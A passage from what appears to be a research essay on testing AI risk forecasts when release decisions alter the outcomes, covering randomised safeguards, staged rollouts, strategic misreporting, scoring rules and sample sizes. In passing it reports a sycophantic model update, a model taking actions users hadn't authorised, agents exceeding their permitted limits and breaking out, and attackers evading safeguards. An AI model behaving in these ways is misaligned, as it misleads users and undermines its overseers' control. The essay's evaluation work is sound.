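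The payments company Stripe used this idea against fraud. It blocked payments that its model classified as fraudulent, so it couldn't find out whether the model was right about them. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes a remedy, letting through a random 5% of the payments that Stripe would otherwise have blocked.

### Weighting incidents by the inverse of each share

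Suppose a released AI model has a million conversations in a month. The developer gives a random 5% of them its standard safeguards and the other 95% stronger ones. The first group has 50 incidents and the second has 475, but the second is 19 times as large. Dividing each count by the group's share of traffic gives the number of incidents to expect if every conversation had the same safeguards:

| Safeguards | Share of traffic | Incidents | Incidents ÷ share |
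|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5% | 50 | 1,000 |
| Stronger | 95% | 475 | 500 |

The stronger safeguards therefore halve the risk, and the evaluator can test a conditional forecast. A forecast of 1,000 incidents with standard safeguards was right, and a forecast of 500 was half the correct number.

Without the split, the evaluator could compare the forecasts only with the 525 incidents that occurred. The correct forecast would look almost twice as high as it should be, and the wrong one would look nearly perfect. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) warns of this mistake in ordinary evaluations.

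Statisticians call the method inverse-probability weighting. Let p be the chance that a conversation gets standard safeguards, and let A be 1 if it gets them and 0 if it doesn't. Let y be the observed outcome and y₀ the outcome the conversation would have with standard safeguards. Averaging over the random draw,

E[A·y ÷ p] = p·y₀ ÷ p = y₀

Medical researchers usually have to estimate p from patients' records, but a developer that draws lots knows it exactly.

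The evaluator can apply the same weights to squared errors to estimate the Brier score a forecast would have received if every conversation had had standard safeguards. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, show that such estimates can be valid even when the forecasting model is wrong, so the evaluator can test the model without assuming it is right.

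The share can be smaller where the danger is greater. *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes a graded version of Stripe's method, in which a payment with a higher risk score had a lower chance of getting through, and the company recorded that chance. Suppose 100,000 of the million conversations concern sensitive subjects, and the developer gives standard safeguards to 2% of these and 4% of the rest. It sees 11 incidents in the sensitive slice and 18 in the other. Each incident in the sensitive slice counts 50 times and each one in the other counts 25 times, so the estimate is 550 + 450, or 1,000 again. The slices contain 29 incidents instead of 50, but the estimate is less precise.

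This test remains valid when forecasts influence release decisions. A high forecast may lead the developer to shrink the slice of conversations, but the weights correct for that as long as the conversations in it are chosen at random. Scoring forecasts this way also removes a forecaster's incentive to steer the decision.

### Can attackers spoil the comparison?

Drawing lots ensures that treatment is unrelated to how a case would have turned out, and that every case has some chance of getting each treatment. But Boyer and colleagues' method also requires that the outcome seen under a treatment be the one that treatment would produce if everyone received it. This condition fails if one person's treatment affects another's outcome, if people act differently because they are in a study, or if the treatment has hidden versions.

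Attackers could easily break this third condition. If the developer assigns safeguards at random to each conversation, someone who is blocked in one can start another. Within 14 attempts, they have a better than even chance of reaching the weaker safeguards. Incidents would then be concentrated in the 5% of conversations with weaker safeguards, and the evaluator would overestimate both the risk with these standard safeguards and the benefit of the stronger ones. Assigning safeguards by account makes this harder, though some attackers have many accounts.

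### Have AI developers randomised their safeguards?

Splitting traffic between model versions is technically routine. Together AI, which hosts AI models, lets customers send 95% of live traffic to one version and 5% to another, then change the shares. OpenAI runs A/B tests before it launches updates, comparing versions of a model across groups of users.

Random assignment can test forecasts only of behaviour that the developer measures. One of these tests missed a serious fault in an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI tried out on a small number of users in April 2025. The users seemed to like the update, but it had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the tests relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage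 patterns, which didn't reveal the problem. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after it finished the rollout.

Developers can also run a safeguard on live traffic without letting it block anything, which is called shadow deployment. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow deployment of new filters for Anthropic's models. The filters flagged 0.05% of traffic, while an earlier version had refused 0.38%. If a shadow filter runs on conversations that have only standard safeguards, the evaluator can see which incidents it would have caught, but not what users would have done after being blocked, such as rewording the request.

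In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for general use and, with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It kept this division for the next versions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic didn't assign the two sets of safeguards by chance, so if Mythos users produced more hacking code, that could reflect their jobs as well as the lifted safeguards.

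### Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout, a developer gives a new model or safeguard to more people over time. An evaluator can compare people who have it with those still waiting, or compare incident rates before and after each stage. Either comparison assumes that the groups or periods are otherwise alike.

Developers often use stages in a way that breaks this assumption. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends gradual access partly because developers can watch for risks and adjust their safeguards as they go. So later users get different protection from earlier ones. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after it took actions that users hadn't authorised. The company rebuilt the safeguards and had restored limited access by July (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*), so the incident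 rates before and after the pause are for two different systems.

The early stage can also change the risk in the later one. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a choice between releasing an AI model to everyone at once and giving it first to defenders. If the defenders use their head start to repair weak software, attackers who get the model later will find fewer targets. A low attack rate after the later release wouldn't show that an immediate public release would have been safe.

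Comparing outcomes before and after a dated change has similar problems. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filters, which divert some requests to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change reduced these diversions by about 85% in testing. But the less capable model had also changed since June, from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so comparing incident rates in June and August would mix the effects of the two changes.

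Randomizing the order of a rollout would make the early and late groups comparable. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it staged access for subscribers because it couldn't predict demand. The stages applied to whole subscription plans, and people on different plans may use a model differently. A developer with limited capacity could instead admit accounts by lottery, with little extra effort.

### Models on either side of a threshold

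Suppose a developer adds extra safeguards to every model with a reported risk of 10% or more. Models reported at 9.9% and 10.1% are probably similar, but only those at 10.1% get the safeguards. Economists call a comparison of such groups a regression discontinuity design. If 10% of the models just below the cutoff cause a serious incident and 5% of those just above it do, the safeguards halve the risk.

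This comparison measures the effect of the decision, not the accuracy of the forecasts. If the forecaster had badly underestimated these models' risk and it was really 40%, the rates would be 40% without safeguards and 20% with them, and the evaluator would still find that the safeguards halve the risk. To test forecasts for models further above the line, the evaluator could double those models' incident rates, but this would assume that the safeguards work equally well on much riskier models.

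A forecaster who knows the cutoff can also make the models just above it very different from those just below it. If the developer withholds models reported at 20% or more, a forecaster seeking a good Brier score may report 20% for safe and dangerous models alike. The withheld models also have no record of public use. The method doesn't work with verbal ratings, because nobody can tell which of the models rated "low" were almost "very low".

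### Strict and lenient reviewers

Courts have a similar problem with bail, because they learn whether a defendant would miss a court date only if the judge releases that defendant before trial. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this *The Selective Labels Problem*, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it as a central difficulty in judging whether AI could improve such decisions.

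Lakkaraju and colleagues, and later Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random and that some judges are more lenient than others. In an invented example of their method, called contraction, two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their court dates, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 do.

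To test an algorithm, the researchers have it pick the 10 riskiest of the 90 people the lenient judge released. Suppose 7 of those 10 missed their court dates, leaving only 11 who did among the other 80. The algorithm would then have done better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people. The researchers know all the outcomes they need because the lenient judge released all 90. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that, with real bail data, this method showed that algorithms can outperform some judges.

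An AI developer could assign models at random to review panels of differing strictness. An evaluator could then use models that the lenient panel released to check warnings about similar models that only the strict panel withheld. The comparison would fail if managers sent the most worrying models to the strict panel, or if the lenient panel added safeguards of its own. Records may not show that either happened, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations that ignore such unrecorded influences are misleading.

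Differences in strictness also can't show how cases that every reviewer refuses would have turned out. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of defendants who aren't eligible for bail. It proposes filling in the missing outcomes by assuming that experts are right when they consistently refuse a type of case. In a test of risk forecasts, this would count every model that all the panels withheld as dangerous, even if the warning was a false alarm, which is the kind of error the test is meant to find.

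### A similar model from another developer

Sometimes one company releases a model much like the one another company withheld. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It estimated that another company would take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. By the end of that month, the UK AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, had comparable abilities (Willison, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10.

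An evaluator could use GPT-5.5's record to estimate what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone. This assumes that the two models would have had equally effective safeguards and similar users, and that equal test scores mean equal danger. Ten attempts are too few to show that the scores are equal. The two decisions also were not independent, because defenders could use Mythos Preview to find and repair weaknesses that attackers might otherwise have exploited with GPT-5.5.

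Anthropic's later release, Fable 5, is no better as a comparison. It is in the same class of models as Mythos Preview, but it came with new filters, so its record can show the risk with those filters, not the risk Anthropic avoided in April.

### When is it acceptable to leave safeguards to chance?

A developer should not decide at random whether to release a model it thinks is dangerous. Patients in a medical trial normally agree to take part and bear most of the risk themselves, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack did not agree to the risk and may never have used the model.

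This objection is much weaker when the experiment covers a small share of traffic and the likely harm is mild and reversible. If a developer was going to launch with standard safeguards, it can give stronger ones to a random 95% of conversations without exposing anyone to extra risk. If it was going to give everyone the stronger safeguards, leaving 5% of conversations with the standard ones, as in the first example, would cause about 25 extra incidents. That might be acceptable if the incidents were rude replies, but not if they were instructions for making a weapon. Avoiding experiments is also risky, since a developer that never compares its safeguards may rely for years on one that doesn't work.

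The developer must also be able to end the experiment, which it can't do after publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that models released this way spread irreversibly and that their use can no longer be controlled. Any random trial would have to take place earlier, while the developer still hosts the model.

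Judging that a harm is mild and reversible is itself a forecast, and it can be wrong. OpenAI expected its sycophantic update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. It later concluded that no launch is really "small", partly because so many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Users may also object to hidden differences in treatment. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to weaken some answers without the user's knowledge. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic expected it to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but critics felt a tool should either do what they asked or tell them it wouldn't. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, WinBuzzer (2026) reported. But telling people which safeguards they have would help attackers find the weaker ones. A developer could instead announce that safeguards vary at random without revealing who has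 which, much as patients in a blinded drug trial know they may receive a placebo.

### Why random slices can't test forecasts of catastrophe

Random assignment works for conversations because there are millions of them and most don't affect one another. But a catastrophe would affect people in both groups. If weaker safeguards helped someone spread a disease, people assigned stronger safeguards would fall ill too. Other dangers, such as a model sabotaging its developer's research, don't involve public conversations.

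To test forecasts of such risks, a developer would have to randomize the release of whole models. In the example of 100 models, it might release one of the 20 that it would otherwise withhold. That model would have a 40% chance of causing a serious incident, and the evaluator would count its outcome 20 times, estimating that either none or all of the 20 models would have caused one. An evaluator can use a random slice of traffic to test a forecast that a model will give harmful answers in one conversation in a thousand, but not a forecast that the model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

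## Can feedback be told apart from caution or strategic reporting?

Few release decisions will ever include a lottery, so an evaluator will usually have only a record of forecasts and outcomes. If the forecasts are too high on average, there are four possible explanations. The forecaster may have made a mistake, or may have deliberately reported a high number because understating a risk seems worse than overstating it. The developer's reaction may have changed the outcome or which report would be most accurate. Or the forecaster may have misreported the risk to get a particular decision.

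The right correction for risk estimates that look too high depends on the cause. A developer could safely lower them if the forecaster is always cautious, but not if they look too high only because the developer acted on them.

### How caution biases a forecast

Caution of this kind is a form of asymmetric loss. Suppose a model is equally likely to cause 10 or 30 minor incidents next month, and the forecaster considers an underestimate four times as bad as an overestimate of the same size. The expected loss from a forecast f is

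½ · 4(30 − f)² + ½ · (f − 10)²

which is lowest when f is 26. The mean is 20, so the forecast is 6 too high on average, even though the forecaster knows the exact odds. The bias shrinks when the outcome is easier to predict. If the two possible counts were 18 and 22, the best forecast would be 21.2, only 1.2 too high.

For yes-or-no events, the same forecaster multiplies the odds by four. A 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9, which become 4 to 9, so the forecaster reports 31%. A 2% risk becomes 7.5%.

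Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that the standard tests can't tell a cautious forecaster from one who fails to use available information. A cautious forecaster adds a larger margin when a model's design is unfamiliar, so unfamiliar designs would predict overestimates in an efficiency regression, as if the forecaster had ignored the design. The effects of caution and unused information can also cancel out, which lets a poor forecaster pass the tests.

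### Estimating caution from past forecasts

In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005), the same three economists turn the problem around and look for the degree of caution that would make the forecasts rational. Let α be the weight the forecaster puts on underestimates and 1 − α the weight on overestimates, so that α is 0.5 for someone who minds both equally. In the simplest version of the method,

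1 − 2α = average error ÷ average size of the errors

In the example, the errors are +4 and −16. They average −6 and their average size is 10, so α is 0.8, four times the 0.2 weight on overestimates.

Some value of α will fit almost any average error, so this step alone can't show that a forecaster is rational. Testing this requires repeating the calculation with the errors weighted by something the forecaster knew, such as each model's score on a hacking test. Steady caution can explain the record if one value of α fits every version, but not if α is 0.8 for models with high scores and 0.4 for the rest.

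Elliott and colleagues tried this on 108 professional forecasters of US output growth. The standard test rejected rationality for nearly 30% of them. When the economists allowed for asymmetric loss, the rejection rate fell to about 5%, which is what chance alone would produce. But they warn that the test has little power with so few forecasts per person, in some cases only 20.

*Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts* applies the method to forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff. Capistrán found that their forecasts were too low from 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and about half a percentage point too high from then until 1998. For the earlier period α was 0.25, as if underpredicting inflation were a third as bad as overpredicting it. For the later period it was 0.80, as if underpredicting were four times as bad. With these values, the forecasts passed the rationality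 test. The estimate for the earlier period relies on 41 observations, and Capistrán warns that such a small sample could severely bias it.

Capistrán interprets the bias to mean that the Federal Reserve feared inflation more under Volcker and his successor, Alan Greenspan, than it had before. He considers several other explanations, but not feedback. One is that the staff were slow to learn how the economy worked, but this would not explain why the bias lasted almost 20 years or why it changed direction so suddenly.

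### How feedback can look like caution

That omission matters in the example of 100 AI models, where the forecaster reports every risk correctly. The forecaster's errors average −10 percentage points and their average size is about 15 points, so α is 0.83. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the forecaster considers underestimates nearly five times as bad as overestimates.

Estimating α separately for each group of models would make matters worse. The estimate is 0.5 for models reported at 2%, 0.68 for those at 10% and 1 for those at 40%. With enough models, the test would reject steady caution, and the evaluator would conclude that the forecaster was irrational after all.

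Feedback can also pass the test. The forecaster in Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model considers overestimates and underestimates equally bad, but shifts its forecast towards the decision-maker's target because the reaction is uncertain. Suppose the AI model that would cause 30 incidents has a target of 20, and the developer is equally likely to prevent 1.8 or 8.2 incidents. The forecast is 23.9 and the outcome is 28.2 or 21.8. The errors average 1.13 and their average size is 3.16, so α is 0.32 and the forecaster seems to consider overestimates twice as bad as underestimates.

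For a model that would cause 10 incidents, the numbers reverse and α is 0.68. A record with models on both sides of the target could therefore reveal the mistake. But if every model is above the target and the reaction is the only source of uncertainty, α is 0.32 no matter how large the gap is. The rationality test would then accept a preference that the forecaster doesn't have.

The Federal Reserve's record doesn't settle whether feedback or caution explains its forecast errors. In Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model, forecasts are too high only when inflation would otherwise be below the target. But Capistrán points out that the staff overpredicted inflation from 1979 to 1983, while it was above 5%. The model would fit only if the committee's unstated target was even higher. The errors fit better with a simpler kind of feedback, in which the staff assumed lower interest rates than the committee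 then set, but they also fit with caution.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

The four explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Does the bias change direction around the target? | Does it remain in sealed forecasts? | Does it follow the forecaster's stake in the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Caution | No | Yes, if the forecaster minds the error itself | No |
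| Feedback | Yes, if the forecaster leans towards the target | No | No |
| Misreporting to steer the decision | Not usually | No | Yes |

Forecasts that lean towards the target from both sides are weak evidence of feedback by themselves, because a cautious forecaster who keeps every estimate close to the usual incident rate will also seem to lean towards the target if it is near that rate. Sealing the forecasts so that release decisions can't respond to them would separate caution from feedback.

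Error and caution are hard to separate because both remain in sealed forecasts. A cautious forecaster's bias should grow with uncertainty, but detecting this would take many forecasts. It would be easier to ask forecasters for both their mean estimate and the figure they would use to be safe. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" partly out of caution, a separate record of its mean estimate would have shown how much of the change was due to caution.

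Sealing forecasts removes both feedback and steering, so telling them apart requires knowing what the forecaster stands to gain. An evaluator could give the same evidence to people who would gain from the release and people who wouldn't, then compare their estimates. The reported numbers may also help. If the developer withholds every model with a reported risk of 20% or more, a forecaster who wants a release has a reason to report 19.9%, while one who wants a good Brier score may report exactly 20%.

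A forecaster who overstates a risk for fear of what would happen after a release is both being cautious and trying to influence the release decision, and no record of forecasts could separate the two motives.

Central banks' interest-rate forecasts show how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. The central banks of Norway and Sweden publish forecasts of rates that they set themselves. Frenkel, Jung and Rülke (2021), in *Testing for the rationality of central bank interest rate forecasts*, found that forecasts a year or more ahead were too high on average. They concluded that asymmetric loss, which means treating errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other, could explain such errors. But the banks publish these forecasts partly to guide investors' expectations, so the errors could also come from attempts to influence those expectations.

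### Why scoring forecasters can reward steering

Paying forecasters for accuracy can encourage strategic reporting. A forecaster can sometimes improve a Brier score by exaggerating a risk, because the developer then takes precautions that make the outcome easier to predict. The incentive to misreport is worse when the forecaster compares options, since nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out.

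Suppose a developer has two filters and installs the one that the forecaster considers less likely to fail within a month. The true chance of failure is 40% for filter A and 95% for filter B. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the developer installs A and the expected Brier score is 0.24. If the forecaster instead reports 99% for A and 95% for B, the developer installs B. The expected score is then 0.0475, which is much better because B is almost certain to fail. The false forecast for A goes undetected because A is never installed.

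Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. According to Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), their result means that if a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats the options alike can ensure that the chosen option is the best one.

### Giving every option a chance

In a decision market, traders bet on what would happen under each option, and the decision-maker uses the prices to choose. Chen, Kash and colleagues studied when such forecasts can be honest. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes their model, in which the decision-maker commits in advance to a rule that turns the forecasts into a probability of choosing each option. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), traders have a strict incentive to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

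The developer could install the better-looking filter 99% of the time and the other filter 1% of the time, then divide the forecaster's Brier score by the installed filter's chance of being chosen. On average, the score then counts both forecasts in full, whichever filter the developer prefers. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.24 + 0.0475, or about 0.29. One who reports 99% for A expects about 0.64, so lying no longer improves the expected score.

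The developer must install the worse filter when the draw selects it, because the incentive disappears if forecasters expect the developer to ignore an unwelcome draw. That makes the method unsuitable for releases too dangerous to leave to chance. Small probabilities also make the scores erratic, because the score for a filter with a 1% chance of being selected is multiplied by 100.

### Paying for good decisions

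Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a different arrangement, in which a forecaster recommends an option and predicts its result, and the decision-maker follows the recommendation. They found that the payment must work like a share in the project. If the forecaster receives $100 when the installed filter lasts the month, recommending A is worth $60 on average and recommending B is worth $5. Offering such shares at a range of prices also reveals the forecaster's estimate, because they will buy at any price below $60.

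This doesn't require a lottery, but the share has to reflect everything that matters. Employees who own stock in an AI developer already have a share in its releases, though the stock price may not reflect harm to outsiders.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* also describes a way to score a recommendation against an outcome that doesn't depend on whether the decision-maker follows it. For example, the developer could attack both filters in a secure test after the forecaster reports. The forecaster would then gain nothing by keeping A out of use, but the test might not match real attacks.

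### Changing the scoring rule

Even when there is only one option to forecast, the forecaster may gain by changing the outcome. Scoring rules of the kind that Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues designed can limit the resulting error. One such rule pays

e^(kf) · (1 + k(1 − f)) if the event happens

e^(kf) · (1 − kf) if it does not

where k is a number that the evaluator chooses. If the report doesn't affect the risk r, the expected payment is highest when f equals r. If it does, the best report satisfies

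f − r = r′(f) ÷ k

where r′(f) is again the change in the realised risk per unit change in the report. A larger k therefore makes the error smaller. For the model whose realised risk is 50% minus the report, the Brier score rewards a report of 33%, which leads to a risk of 17%. When k is 20, the best report is 22.5% and the risk is 27.5%. When k is 100, they are 24.5% and 25.5%.

The drawback is that when k is 20, the rule penalizes a small error about 3,000 times as heavily near a report of 50% as near a report of 10%. A forecaster would have little reason to estimate low risks carefully, and most estimates of catastrophic risk are low.

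### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes competition between forecasters as a remedy. Two or more forecasters report on every option, and the developer acts on the most favourable forecast that any of them gives. The payments are zero-sum. With two forecasters, for example, each could receive their own score minus the other's.

Suppose one forecaster reports 99% for filter A and the other honestly reports 40%, and the developer installs A. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.59, which is worse than the honest forecaster's 0.24. The unpredictability of the outcome adds 0.24 to both scores, so it cancels out when they are compared. Neither forecaster can therefore gain by pushing the developer towards a predictable failure. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the developer chooses the best option, without any lottery.

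Competition works less well when forecasters make honest mistakes. A developer that acts on the most favourable forecast will often pick the one that underestimates the risk most. And if all the forecasters rely on the same incomplete test results, none of them can expose what the others have missed.

### Will forecasters still look for risks?

A forecaster with no reason to lie may also have little reason to investigate. Nieto-Barthaburu (2026), in *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention*, studies a forecaster who can pay for better information about a problem that a policymaker is likely to correct. The forecaster chooses the precision k of this information to minimise

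(1 − μH)² ÷ (t + k) + cost of k

Here t is the precision of public information, μ is the average strength of the policymaker's reaction, and H is the weight the policymaker gives to their own evidence. If the policymaker does nothing, μ is zero and the first term is 1 ÷ (t + k).

In one of the paper's examples, t is 1, H is one half, and the forecaster acquires more precision only while it reduces the expected squared error by more than 0.5 per unit. Without intervention, the initial reduction is 1 per unit, so the forecaster acquires about 0.41 units. If μ is 1, the policymaker corrects half of the problem on average, so the outcome varies only half as much with the problem. This cuts the initial reduction to 0.25 per unit, so the forecaster acquires no precision and relies on public information.

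The policymaker in this model acts on their own evidence rather than the forecast, so the model describes a sealed forecaster well but a company's main risk adviser poorly. A forecaster who expects the developer to find and fix most problems can forecast a low number of incidents without studying the AI system closely. Sealing may therefore leave the developer with a forecaster who has learned very little.

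The effect depends on how the policymaker behaves. Nieto-Barthaburu finds that a policymaker who overreacts strongly enough can make information more valuable, because the overreaction makes outcomes vary more. A developer could also restore the incentive by scoring forecasts of test results that its safeguards don't affect.

### When everyone wants the release

The scoring rules above mostly assume that forecasters care only about their scores. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers an expert who also has a direct interest in the decision, and designs payments that offset that interest. Suppose a model's true risk is 25%, the cut-off for release is 20%, and the forecaster will receive a $10,000 bonus if the model ships. For accuracy, the developer pays $100,000 minus $100,000 times the squared error. For a released model, reporting 19.9% instead of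 25% lowers the expected accuracy payment by only about $260, far less than the bonus. The developer could remove this incentive to underreport by paying the same $10,000 if it withholds the model.

That solution works only if the decision-maker knows the forecaster's interest and wants the truth. Inside an AI developer, the forecaster and the executives may both own stock and worry about falling behind competitors. A low estimate then benefits them all but misleads regulators and the public. The executives would have little reason to adopt a payment scheme that penalized such estimates.

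Comparing employees' estimates would reveal little if all the employees stood to gain from the release. An evaluator would also need estimates from outsiders who had seen the same evidence, but outsiders have interests too. Elliott and colleagues cite models in which forecasters distort their reports to impress clients with their ability. An outside reviewer may hesitate to give a high risk estimate if they depend on the developer for access, or a low one if they have a reputation for warnings.

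## How many outcomes would a valid test need?

Even when forecasts don't affect outcomes, a test can have too little data to be useful. In the example of 100 AI models, the poor forecaster makes new forecasts after the release decisions and reports a 5% risk for 60 models whose true risk averages 10%. Nobody reacts to these new forecasts, so the standard tests are valid. But a test at the 5% significance level would reject the forecasts only if at least eight of the models caused incidents. The expected number is six, and the test would fail to detect the understated risk about three times in four.

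### What does a clean record prove?

Suppose a developer releases 20 models and none of them causes a serious incident. If each model has a risk r, the chance of such a record is (1 − r)²⁰. That is 36% when r is 5%, and it doesn't fall to 5% until r is about 14%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the general formula for the highest risk that n cases without an event can't rule out with 95% confidence:

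upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

20 clean releases are compatible with a risk of up to about 14% per release. Ruling out a risk above 1% would take 299 clean releases.

For a single release, the upper limit is 95%. METR took some reassurance from the weeks that Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use without a major incident. One release without an incident could provide very little of that reassurance by itself. The reassurance also depended on the belief that a dangerous model would probably have shown signs of danger by then.

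### Telling one risk from another

Power, the chance that a test detects a real fault, depends on how many outcomes there are and how far the forecast is from the truth. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of cases needed. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, it is

N = [1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

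where p₀ is the forecast risk and p₁ is the true risk. Each square root measures how much a single yes-or-no outcome varies. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 makes the test succeed 80% of the time when the forecast is wrong.

| Forecast risk | True risk | Releases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | About 11 |
| 10% | 20% | About 85 |
| 5% | 10% | About 185 |
| 1% | 2% | About 980 |
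| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 9,900 |

A developer that released a model every month would need about 7 years to tell a 10% risk of an incident per release from a 20% risk, and about 82 years to tell 1% from 2%. With only 20 releases, a test of a 10% forecast would detect a true risk of 20% about one time in five. It could never show that the forecast was too high, because even if the true risk were 10%, there would be a 12% chance of no incidents in 20 releases.

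Common misbehaviour is much easier to measure. Distinguishing a rate of 10 harassing replies per 100,000 from a rate of 20 takes about 99,000 replies, which a popular model can produce in minutes. But even a very precise measurement of that rate gives the developer only one forecast error for one model.

### Do related models count as separate cases?

The formula assumes that outcomes are independent. A developer's models often share training data, methods and filters, so one flaw can affect several of them. Researchers who study pupils in classes or patients in clinics have the same problem, and correct for it by multiplying the required sample by a "design effect". *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it as

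design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. If models come in families of five and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, and the 85 releases needed to tell 10% from 20% become 153. If ρ is 1, a family is worth no more than a single model.

In education, ρ, the correlation between outcomes in the same group, is usually between 0 and 0.2. It could be higher for AI models, since a single software flag switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for all its contractors' traffic. If ρ were 0.5, 20 releases in four families of five would provide about as much information as seven independent releases, and a clean record would be compatible with a risk of roughly 36% per release.

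### What would make "low" testable?

All these calculations need a number to test. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", but no count of incidents could have contradicted either rating. The limits that companies set for themselves have the same problem. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any measurable condition.

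Intelligence agencies also write forecasts in words, but analysts in one unit made theirs testable by adding numerical probabilities, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely". This allowed Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, to score 1,514 forecasts from about six years of reports. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. About 16% of the unit's forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", and about 20% of the numerical ones described events too vaguely for anyone to be sure whether they had happened.

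Researchers can also assign probabilities to imprecisely worded forecasts afterwards. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* does this for fourteen documents on political subjects. But a failed test might then mean only that the researcher and the forecaster understood the wording differently.

A developer could define "low" as a range, such as a 1–5% chance of a serious incident per release. The evaluator would reject the rating only if the outcomes were implausible for every probability in the range. With 20 releases, it would take at least four incidents, a rate of 20%, to show that the rating was too low. Showing that it was too high would take 299 releases without an incident. Narrower ranges are easier to test and preserve more information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical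 forecasts into categories like those in common verbal scales, which consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

A usable record might read: "On 1 March, we estimate a 1–5% chance that this model, released with these filters, will cause an incident costing more than $1 million by 31 August, as judged by this outside panel." The developer would have to file such a record for every model, including those it wasn't worried about, and later note whether the filters ran and whether the panel found an incident.

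### Pooling developers' records

Five developers with 17 releases each would together have the 85 releases needed to tell 10% from 20%. They would have to agree on what counts as an incident, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that any analysis across many incidents needs a common taxonomy and reporting system.

Existing records fall well short of what a valid test would need. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 102 evaluations of AI agents and 22 reports of incidents in which agents exceeded their permitted limits. To estimate how often agents exceed their limits, a researcher needs to know how many attempts each agent was allowed, at which attempt the run ended, how it ended, and which forbidden actions the system blocked. None of the evaluations reported all of this, and 79 counted running out of attempts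 as a failure.

The risk of a breakout grows with the number of attempts. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking out on each attempt has about a 10% chance over 10 attempts and 63% over 100, if nothing else ends the run. The mix of tasks also matters. Bouke calculates from developers' figures that agents coordinated outside their permitted scope about 47 times as often on tasks that were never solved as on tasks that were. A developer could therefore look more reckless than its competitors just because it gives its agents harder tasks.

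Missing reports would bias a pooled test towards approving low forecasts. If developers forecast a 10% risk for each of 85 models and report eight incidents, the forecasts look accurate. But if another eight incidents went unreported, the true rate was about 19%. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) warns that public incident databases mainly capture highly visible events, and recommends getting audit data directly from the organisations that use the systems.

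Errors can also cancel out between developers, as they can over time, so a pooled record could pass a bias test even if every developer's forecasts were poor.

### Can common failures predict rare ones?

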